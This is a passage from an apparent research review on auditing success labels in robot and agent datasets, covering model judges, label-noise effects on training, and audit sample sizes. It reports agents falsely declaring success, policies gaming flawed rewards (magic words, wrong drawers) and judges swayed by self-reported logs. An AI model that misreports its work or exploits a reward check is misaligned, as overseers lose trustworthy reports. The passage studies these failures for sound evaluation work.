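| Simulator's built-in check | 611 | 1,398 | 20.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, asked directly | 397 | 505 | 10.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, conditions written first | 159 | 44 | 4.1% |

The generated picture helps only in writing the conditions. When Lyu and colleagues also showed it to a smaller judge during the final check, agreement fell from 96.8% to 90.4%. The picture shows one acceptable result, so a judge that sees it may reject others that are equally good.

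A judge can be more accurate than a benchmark's built-in checker. When Lyu and colleagues rescored four other policies, their judge's label differed from the built-in checker's on 8,677 of 26,000 episodes. Annotators who did not know which method had produced each label agreed with the judge in 95.4% of these cases. Rescoring lowered one policy's success rate from 86.8% to 46.3%.

These results are encouraging but probably overstate the judge's accuracy. The simulator provides three clean camera views, and the human annotators also worked from the final images. If a lid looks closed in every image but isn't, the judge and the annotator will agree on the wrong label.

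### Reading an agent's transcript

Advani tested whether a judge could recognise customer-service agents' false successes from the conversation. The test used 295 episodes from tau2-bench and five judges released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Advani uses AUROC to measure how well each judge's failure scores rank false successes above true ones. Guessing gives 0.5. The best of 28 combinations of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, scored 0.64. With about 100 episodes in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.08.

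Checklists, turn-by-turn instructions and the benchmark's list of expected actions did not help the judges much. With the list, Sonnet was still at 0.63. The judges apparently had the information they needed but failed to use it. Newer models might do better, but nobody seems to have repeated this test with models from late 2026.

Simple text classifiers did better. They count words and word pairs, and learn from labelled conversations which ones go with false success. On tasks not in their training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85.

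Part of this lead may come from recognising the type of customer service, because telecom accounts for 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones. A rule that only identified telecom conversations would score about 0.71. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, they scored only 0.66 to 0.70, hardly better than the best judge. One of the classifiers improved to 0.79 to 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain.

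Advani also compares how many false successes a person would find by reviewing the most suspicious 10% of episodes. The classifier's list contained 72% of them and the best judge's list 13%. The share of flags that were right (50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge) can't be compared directly, because false successes were much more common in the judge's test data. The published figures imply that they made up about 45% of it, against 7% of the classifier's. On the classifier's data, the judge would catch roughly 16% of the false successes, and about 11% of its flags would be right. The classifier is therefore clearly the better choice for a service with labelled past conversations, but it has only learned what failures in that service usually look like and doesn't verify that a refund went through.

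### Why the AppWorld scores do not measure success detection

Advani reports a similar contrast for AppWorld, the simulated personal apps, where the best judge scored 0.54 and a classifier scored 0.95. These scores can't establish that the classifier is better than the judge.

The judges saw 200 episodes in which the agent had failed. The agent had written "success" in 100 of them and "fail" in the other 100. The prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time. If it was equally confident in each answer, its AUROC would have been 0.5. A score of 0.54 is therefore compatible with both a perfect judge and a useless one.

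Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC was 0.27 to 0.37, well below 0.5, so it usually rated the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures. It may have mistaken the false successes for real ones, or it may have correctly rejected all 200 with slightly different confidence. The AUROC alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

The classifier's 0.95 appears to measure how well it predicts, from the sequence of calls, whether a failing agent wrote "success" or "fail", which an auditor can read directly from the status field. Advani describes the classifiers as separating false successes from true ones, but the AppWorld test counts in the paper's appendix add up to 1,879, exactly the number of failed episodes with a status. This suggests that the test set contained no true successes.

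The 0.95 does show that agents that admit failure behave differently from those that don't. For example, they more often retry an order or start again after reporting. A test of whether a classifier or a judge can find wrong labels would compare the 1,425 false "success" statuses with the 589 true ones from the same agents.

### Web and desktop tasks

AgentRewardBench (2025) has expert labels for 1,302 recordings of web agents. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports that every judge tested on AgentRewardBench had a precision below 70%, meaning that more than 30% of its success verdicts were wrong.

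Newer judges are more precise on part of the same data but reject many successes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) covers 292 of the recordings, 32% of them successful. General-purpose language models had a precision of 77% to 89% but recognised only 35% to 65% of the successes. Kev-4B, a smaller model built for quick decisions, recognised 88%, with a precision of 65%. Someone collecting training examples might accept losing half the successes to get a cleaner set, but a judge that strict would put an agent's estimated success rate well below the true rate.

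These precisions apply to agents that mostly fail. If Kev-4B had the same sensitivity and specificity on an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, its precision would be about 90%.

*AgentHorizon* tests whether judges notice small departures from the instruction in much longer recordings. People recorded themselves doing two closely related computer tasks, and Lù and colleagues created failures by swapping the instructions. In one 115-step recording, the swapped instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person uses a pentagon, and everything after that mistake looks competent.

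On the 528 hardest items, GPT-5.5 had the best balanced accuracy, 80.9%, when it worked as an agent that could search the recording. It rejected 90% of the failures and accepted 72% of the successes. It scored 68.6% when given the whole recording at once. Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, falling from 77.6% to 70.4%. On the easier items, the best judges scored about 95%. Lù and colleagues chose the hard items because three other models often got them wrong, so 80.9% is not an estimate for ordinary recordings.

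### What the judge should see

A judge needs the record of what happened, and it is safer without the agent's account. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Some faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because its input was identical for both. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it found every fault of these types and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. Step-by-step checking worked much better here than in Advani's test, probably because the faults were simple and the environment was small.

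Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, show how a robot's own report can mislead a judge. They took clips of a robot losing progress and added one line of text describing it as making progress. Three judges from 2026 changed correct verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than with a neutral line. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the line overturned 32 of 91 correct verdicts, but only one when there was a warning that the log might be inaccurate.

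The evidence given to a judge should not include the self-reported label it is checking. Otherwise the judge may repeat the label, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

### Which labels can a judge screen?

Judges are good enough to screen for failures that are visible at the end of an episode: the robot never picked up the object, left it in the wrong place or moved the wrong one. Chen took one episode from each of 200 public community datasets. A person could determine the outcome in 135 of them, and the four general-purpose models agreed with that person on 93% to 94% of those 135.

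In the other 65 clips, a third of the sample, even the human labeller couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. A judge that must answer yes or no will still label each of them, and nothing in the dataset will distinguish those labels from well-founded ones. It is better to let the judge answer "unclear" and store that answer.

Images are enough to check a label when they clearly show the outcome, which is hard to predict from the task's name. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged 77 of 80 episodes correctly in two of Chen's tasks, unclipping a cable and placing a ring on a peg. The outcomes of both tasks are easy to see. Bedi's simulated peg insertion was also easy to judge from a camera with a clear view. But an electrical plug that stops a millimetre short of its socket may look fully inserted, whichever model checks the image.

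A judge that sees only four or ten frames can also miss brief events between frames, such as a spill or a touch. Most of the remaining errors in *PROVE* involved starting appliances, such as a kettle or a microwave, or closing things completely, such as a refrigerator door. More frames would help with some of these, but detecting that a door is open by a few millimetres requires a closer camera or a contact switch.

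Where contact is hidden, a force sensor could help show whether a plug is seated or a screw is tight, and the electrical current could show whether a kettle is on. There is still little evidence that such data would improve a judge. Four of *FailBench*'s sources include force or sound recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the judges only images. In Bedi's simulation, adding force data to the joint data made no measurable difference.

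There is less reason to rely on a judge for software tasks. If the task was to issue a refund, the payment record is better evidence than any reading of the conversation. A judge is more useful for requirements that the final state doesn't record, such as whether the agent asked for permission first. Where a judge is the only practical option, an auditor can estimate its error rates on a hand-labelled sample and use them to correct the overall success rate, but this won't reveal which of the remaining labels are wrong.

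## What do wrong labels do to training?

The harm from a wrong label depends largely on how the training method uses it. Suppose the robot from the earlier examples drops its cup on the floor and the episode still gets a success label.

### A dropped cup labelled as a success

In imitation learning, a failed episode labeled as a success becomes an example to copy. One bad example among thousands of good ones probably does little harm, but many similar ones can ruin a policy. Bedi (*Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, 2026) trained policies on three simulated pick-and-place tasks with 80 demonstrations each. In 64 of the 80, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object. The policies succeeded in 10.7%, 64.0% and 13.3% of attempts, compared with 93.3%, 90.7% and 97.3% for policies trained only on clean demonstrations. An 80% share of bad examples is extreme, but more data of the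 same kind wouldn't help, because the policy would keep learning the same wrong action at the same stage of the task.

In filtered self-training, the robot attempts a task, a check selects the successes, and the developer retrains the policy on them and repeats the cycle. Wan and colleagues give the example of RoboCat, a robot model that practises new tasks and learns from the attempts a checking model accepts.

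A made-up example shows how one kind of false success can spread. The first policy puts the cup on the shelf in 20% of attempts. In another 10% it lets go just short of the shelf, and the check always accepts these near misses. The remaining 70% are obvious failures, of which the check accepts 5%. It accepts 95% of the true successes. If each new policy reproduces the mix of episodes in its training set, which is a simplification, the mix changes as follows:

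| Policy | Cup on shelf | Near miss | Obvious failure | Share of failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% | 70% | 17% |
| After one round | 58% | 31% | 11% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 64% | 35% | 1% | 98% |
| After three rounds | 63% | 37% | 0% | nearly 100% |

The success rate triples, but near misses also rise from 10% to 37%. The check rejects 83% of failures at the start but almost none by the end, because nearly all the remaining failures are the kind it accepts. If it had instead accepted a random 17% of failures in every round, the success rate would have reached 98% after three rounds.

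In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new attempts, and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. One common algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and gives attempt $i$ an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future. Suppose that out of four attempts, one puts the cup on the shelf, one drops it but gets a success label, and two get correct failure labels. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The algorithm encourages the drop exactly as much as the success. If dropping the cup is easier to learn, it may become the policy's main behaviour.

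### A placed cup labelled as a failure

In imitation learning, labeling a success as a failure mostly reduces the amount of training data, assuming the developer discards failures. This matters little if many good examples remain, unless the check always rejects one kind of success. If it rejects every cup placed with its handle facing the wall, for example, the data will contain no examples of that placement. In filtered self-training, the loss recurs every round.

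A wrong failure label can make reinforcement learning discourage a successful attempt. If two of four attempts succeed but one of them is labelled a failure, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are +1.73 for the recognised success and −0.58 for each of the others, so the algorithm discourages the second correctly placed cup as much as the real failures. If both successes are labelled failures, all four rewards are 0 and the group provides no training signal.

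False failures are common when language models train on mathematics, because rigid rules reject valid answers written in an unexpected form (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, 2025). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. Repairing the errors during training raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5, a modest gain given how many of the rejections were wrong.

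### Why some errors average out and others take over

Wan and colleagues divide the uses of a success score by whether any process searches for attempts that score highly. When a developer cleans a fixed dataset or ranks finished policies, the episodes were produced without access to the score. They argue that errors then average out, so the check's average accuracy matters most. When the score is used as a training reward, training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highly, so a single kind of failure that the check accepts can make the score useless.

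This distinction is useful but slightly oversimplified. Errors in a fixed dataset average out only if they are spread over many different behaviours, and Bedi's early drops were not. Repeated self-training also falls between the two categories, because each filtering step works on a fixed set of episodes, but the next set comes from a policy trained on the episodes the filter kept.

Random errors are easier to analyse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe their effect with Youden's index:

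$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

This is the chance that a success gets the reward minus the chance that a failure gets it. A perfect check has a $J$ of 1 and guessing has a $J$ of 0. In their simplified model of GRPO, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $J$ can change the direction of learning. Above 0, wrong answers eventually die out, however noisy the labels. At 0 nothing improves, and below 0 wrong answers take over. Their experiments on Python programming showed the same change of direction at 0.

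By this standard, a policy could in theory learn even from poor robot labels if their errors were random, though learning would be much slower with the worst of them. The original RoboTwin checkers have a $J$ of about 0.90 on π0.5's episodes, the built-in checks of the simulated kitchen benchmark have a $J$ of 0.41, and Claude Code's declarations of success in RUIBench have a $J$ of 0.18. But the errors in these labels follow patterns. A checker that counts a bell as pressed whenever the gripper stops above it will do so every time, so a policy can learn to stop there without pressing the bell.

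### Experiments that vary the two errors separately

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in video games and grid worlds using rewards from vision-language models. These agents did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring, and in the game Montezuma's Revenge they received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues tested the two errors separately, starting from a correct reward. They either removed the reward from a percentage of the rewarded states or added a small one-off reward of 0.1 to a percentage of the map's locations. The added rewards did more harm, but the two percentages aren't comparable because a map has far more locations than goals. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the harm from false rewards because genuine ones are very rare.

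In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals, changing the reward in one way at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems after training.

| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
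| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With random errors, neither type is consistently worse. False successes cost Qwen slightly more, while false failures cost OLMo much more. The large difference appears when the errors have a pattern. The models simply stopped using the rejected format and lost almost nothing. When the reward rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. (Avoiding a false failure isn't always free, though. A rule that rejected answers without the common format cost OLMo about nine points.)

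When false success labels follow a pattern, a model can learn to produce the behavior that earns the reward, and the damage depends on what that behavior is. Models rewarded for writing "Certainly" put the word before mostly sound reasoning. Models rewarded for writing "python" wrote code they couldn't run and then made up a result. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word did it no harm.

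The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the rule for near-correct answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. There were fewer false successes at the start, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low. A robot checker with a loose distance threshold is similar, so tightening it on one side might not help.

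Two other language-model experiments suggest that the difference between random false successes and random false failures is small. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' programming models scored 14.6 when false successes dominated and 16.0 when false failures did, with the same $J$ of 0.3. The score with correct rewards was 20.8. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a grid of programming runs with each error rate set between 5% and 50%:

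| Random false-success rate | Random false-failure rate | Best score in training |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.892 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.878 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.896 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.781 |

Most settings had only one run, and according to the paper, the results should not be taken as evidence that either kind of error is generally preferable. Training with labels no better than coin flips still gave a score of 0.781, which suggests that much of that score came from something other than the labels.

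Even false successes that follow a pattern do no harm if the model can't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which weak programming tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems barely changed. In another study they cite, the reward came from a language-model judge that could be fooled by a stock opening phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

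For developers who filter episodes before imitation learning, false successes are clearly worse than false failures, even when the errors are random. Suppose a policy succeeds in 500 of 1,000 episodes. A strict check that accepts 35% of successes and 5% of failures keeps 200 episodes, 12.5% of them bad. A lenient check that accepts 95% of successes and 65% of failures keeps 800, 41% of them bad. Both checks have a $J$ of 0.3, so they are about equally informative in the simple model of reinforcement learning, but the strict check produces a smaller and much cleaner training set.

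### What happens on robots

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot policy is trained on rewards from a flawed visual judge. They used reinforcement learning to train the policy to open the middle of three drawers. The reward was the probability of success that *Robometer*'s model estimated from eight frames. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's exact measure of the task. The simulation figures below are calculated from the published changes.

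| Reward in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's exact measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer far more often, which a developer watching only the success rate would have missed. On the real arm, with 120 trials per row, policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer 14.2 points more often than those trained on the exact measure (95% interval about 4 to 25 points).

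The judge was reasonably accurate overall. It ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but the figure was only 54% when the failure was a wrong drawer. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 for all attempts together. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The ideal policy makes each attempt $\tau$ more or less likely according to its reward:

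$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. When $\beta$ is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of all attempts. Wrong-drawer attempts could therefore become more common without scoring higher than successes, as long as they scored higher than the many attempts that achieved nothing. The same was true of the near misses in the self-training example.

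Luo and colleagues applied this reasoning to a second task, stacking a red cube on a block beside a decoy. Before training, they predicted that stacks on the decoy would increase in one of three arrangements. These stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. This strongly supports the explanation, although the evidence covers only two tasks.

They also corrected the reward without human labels. After each attempt, the software moved the objects not named in the instruction back to their original positions, re-rendered the images and had Robometer score them. The policy then learned the drawer task about as well as with the exact measure, and opened the wrong drawer only slightly more often than before training. Re-rendering requires a simulator, so the method wouldn't work for training on a physical robot, but the resulting policies did well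 on the real arm.

Wan and colleagues noted in September 2026 that nobody had measured how far a robot policy can optimise against a learned judge before the score stops reflecting how well the robot does the task. *CriticHack* partly fills that gap, but it compares whole rewards and does not vary the rates of false successes and false failures separately. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) sets each rate separately at 10%, 30% and 50%, but it does so in a detector that signals when a planning model should issue its next command, not in training. Error rates of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false successes hurt performance badly because the planner moved on too early. False failures did less damage because the detector was usually right at a later check, though a real detector might repeat the same error for much longer.

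The evidence on training with separately controlled error rates therefore comes from language models and simple games, and applying it to robots is an extrapolation. The language-model evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of training with checks on software agents' work, so it is largely untested how training on false completion claims like those described earlier affects an agent.

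### Correcting labels or deleting episodes

A developer who finds a wrong label can delete the episode or correct the label. Holk and colleagues compared the two options on a real robot. They audited the "Table" set, in which 30% of the instructions were wrong, then trained one policy with the flagged episodes deleted and another with those episodes' instructions replaced by the audit method's suggestions.

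| Training data | All stages, 80 trials | Placing only, 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 73.8% | 50% |
| Flagged episodes deleted | 78.8% | 40% |
| Flagged episodes relabelled | 90.0% | 65% |

Deletion added only four successes in 80 trials, which could easily be chance. The gain of 13 successes from relabelling is more convincing, but these trials don't show how much results would vary if the team retrained the policies. Holk and colleagues suggest that deletion hurt placing because it removed good examples of a difficult movement. That is plausible, but the drop from 50% to 40% reflects a difference of only two trials.

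Corrections have to be accurate to help. On the "Bottle-mug" set, relabelling with a newer method, whose corrections were nearly always right, raised the success rate from 62.5% to 77.5% over 40 trials. An older method, whose corrections were right 67.2% of the time, resulted in a success rate of 60.0%.

In simulation, Holk and colleagues deleted the flagged episodes. Success rose from 58.7% to 77.5% on LIBERO's goal tasks but fell from 86.2% to 83.2% on its object tasks, a difference within the margin of error. The policy could often infer an object task from the scene without using the instruction. When the researchers asked for a different object from the one the scene suggested, deleting the flagged episodes raised success from 15.0% to 30.9%.

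These results concern wrong instructions attached to good movements, so they apply only partly to success labels. Correcting the label on a success marked as a failure recovers a good example, and an episode in which the robot opened the upper drawer could be relabelled as a valid demonstration of "open the upper drawer". An episode in which the robot dropped a cup can't be reused this way in ordinary imitation learning. Some newer methods can still learn from it, because they train on both good and bad episodes with quality labels and are prompted for good behaviour when the robot runs. Wan and colleagues cite π0.7, a robot policy trained with human labels for quality and mistakes, as an example. For these methods, correcting the label is clearly better than deleting the episode.

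### When cleaning doesn't help

Bedi's experiment with early drops was a test of automatic cleaning. Since the drop occurred while the robot was lifting the object, it seemed sensible to divide each demonstration into four phases, score each phase with the measure that worked best for it, and combine the rankings. Every cleaning method kept the best-ranked 60 of the 80 demonstrations. These are the average success rates over five training runs:

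| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 demonstrations | 10.7% | 64.0% | 13.3% |
| One measure for the whole episode | 92.0% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| One measure applied to every phase | 91.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% |
| A different measure for each phase | 86.0% | 78.0% | 22.7% |

Choosing a measure for each phase was never the best of the three methods and was the worst on two tasks. According to Bedi, only the lifting phase contained the defect, so averaging its ranking with three irrelevant ones weakened the useful signal. On Task 2, the whole-episode measure gave a lower average than no cleaning, but its five runs varied too much (90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100%) for that comparison to be informative.

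Only 16 of Bedi's 80 demonstrations were clean, so even a perfect ranking would have left 44 defective ones among the 60 kept. That would have cut the defective share only from 80% to 73%, and it is hard to see why such a small change would raise success on Task 1 from 10.7% to 92.0%. Bedi also concludes that the best measures don't transfer between tasks, but the published table lists the same measure for two of the three tasks in every phase.

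Even so, the result suggests that a more elaborate filter may not train a better policy. Bedi cites an earlier experiment on a similar task, where filtering with the measure that best detected defective demonstrations produced the worst policy. Several measures in that experiment detected defects almost perfectly only because defective episodes differed in length from the others.

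## How should an audit be designed, and how many episodes does it need?

Checking about 300 of the 1,000 cup episodes is enough to estimate the true success rate to within 4 percentage points. A larger sample would narrow that margin, but it wouldn't correct errors caused by a vague success criterion or a reviewer who can see the labels, so the auditor has to define the criterion clearly and hide the labels first.

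### The criterion and the reference outcome

The auditor should write the success criterion after looking at the starting scene but before seeing any outcomes. In *PROVE*, Lyu and colleagues found that when a model wrote the success conditions from the instruction alone, a judge applying them rejected 17.8% of true successes, mostly because they demanded things the scene didn't require. Adding pictures of the starting scene and the target object cut this rate to 7.8%. A person who writes criteria without looking at the scene could make the same mistake.

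The reference outcome should come from evidence that the labeller could not have influenced. One test is whether the evidence would also be wrong if the labeller were wrong. If a robot misjudges a shelf's position, its joint readings fail this test, but a scale under the shelf passes. In a simulator, the auditor can use object positions that neither the policy nor its success rule reads. To check whether a software agent issued a refund, the auditor should read the payment record directly rather than rely on the confirmation the agent received.

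Code that turns positions or records into a verdict is also a checker, so a person should review a random sample of its verdicts, even after a targeted defect search such as SimAudit.

Without a suitable sensor or record, the reference has to come from someone who didn't run the episode. That person should not see the label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the human reviewer an AI judge's verdict, which biased the reviewer towards agreeing with it. Folder names can also reveal the label. For example, DROID keeps its raw recordings in folders marked "success" and "failure".

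Reviewers should see labelled successes and failures in random order and answer the same question about each. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of physically implausible motion in simulated benchmarks, one person watched all 400 episodes but answered one question about those an automatic detector had flagged and a different question about the rest. The reviewer must have known which episodes had been flagged.

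### Two reviewers and a "cannot tell" option

Two people should score at least part of the sample independently. The share of episodes on which they agree can be misleading, because two reviewers who both answer "success" almost every time will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual thresholds of 0.6 for acceptable agreement and 0.8 for strong agreement.

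In *PROVE*, the second annotator agreed with the first on 95.4% of 1,000 episodes. About 58% of the episodes were successes, so if both annotators labeled successes at that rate, chance agreement would be 51% and kappa would be 0.91. In a dataset with 95% successes, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of only 0.52. Many robot datasets have success rates closer to 95% than to 58%.

An acceptable kappa doesn't make a source of labels safe to use. When GPT-6.1 Sol was asked directly whether each kitchen episode had succeeded, its answers had a kappa of 0.72 with the human labels, but it labeled 14.5% of the failures as successes.

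Agreement between reviewers also depends on the length of the recordings. *RoboGaze* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict robot video, had two people annotate each of its 914 clips. Their kappa on whether a clip contained a failure was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds. Someone auditing long household tasks should expect more disagreement than someone auditing single grasps, and plan for a third reviewer to decide disputed cases.

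Reviewers' mistakes limit how low an error rate an audit can establish. If two equally accurate reviewers make independent mistakes and disagree on 4.6% of episodes, each is wrong about 2.4% of the time. One such reviewer would wrongly flag about seven of 300 correct labels. Two reviewers can also make the same mistake, and kappa can't be used to detect these shared mistakes.

Reviewers also need to be able to answer "cannot tell". Suppose they check 200 episodes labelled as successes, find that 37 were failures, and can't determine the outcome of another 12. The false-success share is then between 18.5% and 24.5%, and the auditor should publish both figures. If a third of the episodes are unclear, as in the sample of community datasets described earlier, the range is so wide that reviewing more episodes is pointless and the project needs another camera or sensor.

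Some systems count an unclear outcome as a failure. Lyu and colleagues instructed GPT-6.1 Sol to do this, but also to set a separate field whenever the evidence was insufficient. An auditor who keeps such a field can separate the doubtful failures from the clear ones.

### Which episodes to check

Checking only the episodes labelled as successes gives the share of success labels that are wrong, which may be all that someone filtering a training set needs. It can't give the label's sensitivity or the true success rate, because both depend on successes that were labelled as failures, such as the 35 placed cups in the cup data.

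Reviewing only the episodes on which two sources of labels disagree has a similar weakness, because it misses the errors that both sources make. Lyu and colleagues' blind review of 8,677 disagreements was a good way to decide between the built-in checks and their judge, but it did not cover the other 17,323 episodes, on which the two agreed.

A better plan is to sample at random from both the labelled successes and the labelled failures, then weight each group's result by its size. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* extends this to different kinds of flag. When a flag involved part of the robot, the reviewer confirmed the problem in 9 of 10 checked episodes from one policy but 3 of 11 from another. None of the 15 checked flags involving a shelf rack was real. An unweighted average would depend on how many flags of each kind the auditor checked.

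The auditor should then publish the two-by-two table of labels against outcomes for each task and each policy, with the number of episodes checked in every cell. Readers can calculate any error rate from those counts.

### How many checks?

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Ruling out an error rate of 5% at the same confidence level requires only 59 checks without an error.

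If there are errors, the number of checks needed for a 95% margin of error $d$ is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

| Expected error rate | Checks for ±5 points | Checks for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 203 |
| 10% | 138 | 384 |
| 20% | 246 | 683 |
| 50% | 384 | 1,067 |

The number of episodes to check depends little on the size of the dataset, unless the sample is a large part of it. DROID has about 76,000 episodes labelled as successes, and estimating their error rate to within 3 percentage points would take 382 checks if the expected rate is 10%. At two minutes per video, one reviewer could do this in about 13 hours. Reviewing time is therefore unlikely to explain why DROID has no published error rate, although the outcome may not be visible in many of the videos.

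Estimating the error rate of each task takes more episodes than estimating one rate for the whole dataset. If an auditor checks 30 episodes of each of ten tasks, a task with 3 errors has an estimated error rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 26%. (This is a Wilson interval, which works better than the formula above for small samples.) A few checks per task can still catch the worst problems. If half of a task's success labels are wrong, checking five of them gives a 97% chance of finding at least one error. An auditor could check five episodes of every task first, then use the remaining checks on the tasks where errors appeared.

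Errors often come in groups, because a faulty check affects every episode of its task. This matters if the auditor has sampled only some tasks but wants to draw conclusions about all of them. Suppose the errors of two episodes from the same task have a correlation of 0.1. Checking 30 episodes from each of ten tasks then provides about as much information as

$$\frac{300}{1 + 29 \times 0.1} \approx 77$$

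independent checks. Checking one episode from each of many tasks is better. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* did this for one benchmark, taking one unflagged episode from each of 50 random tasks per policy.

When grouping is unavoidable, the auditor can calculate the interval with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups at random and recalculates the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled its 82 scientific papers 10,000 times this way, because comments on the same paper tend to resemble each other. For robots, the groups would be tasks or scenes. Lyu and colleagues' Wilson intervals treat the 6,500 episodes in *PROVE* as independent, although they consist of ten attempts in each of 650 scenes. Those intervals are probably too narrow for generalizing to new scenes.

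### Auditing the 1,000 cup episodes

The cup data have 815 labelled successes and 185 labelled failures. Suppose the auditor checks 200 of the successes and finds 37 false, then checks 100 of the failures and finds that 19 were in fact successes. The estimated true success rate is

$$0.815 \times \frac{163}{200} + 0.185 \times \frac{19}{100} = 0.699$$

This is 69.9%, close to the true 70%. The margin of error is about 3.9 points for the success rate in these 1,000 episodes. It is about 4.9 points for the policy's success rate in general, because another 1,000 attempts would have turned out slightly differently.

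If the auditor ignored the labels and checked 300 episodes at random, the margin for the 1,000 episodes would be 4.3 points. Matching the 3.9 points reached with the labels would take about 342 random checks. The labels save only about 42 checks because they are too unreliable to replace much human work.

The best split of checks between labelled successes and labelled failures depends on the aim. For estimating the success rate alone, checking 244 labelled successes and 56 labelled failures would be slightly better than checking 200 and 100, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. But checking only 56 labelled failures gives a less precise estimate of how many successful episodes are wrongly labelled as failures.

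### Correcting the reported rate

An auditor might be able to measure the label's error rates once and then use them to correct every later success rate without more checking. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula for this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Labelled successes come from two groups. They include a share of the true successes, equal to the sensitivity, and a share of the true failures, equal to one minus the specificity:

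$$\text{reported} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

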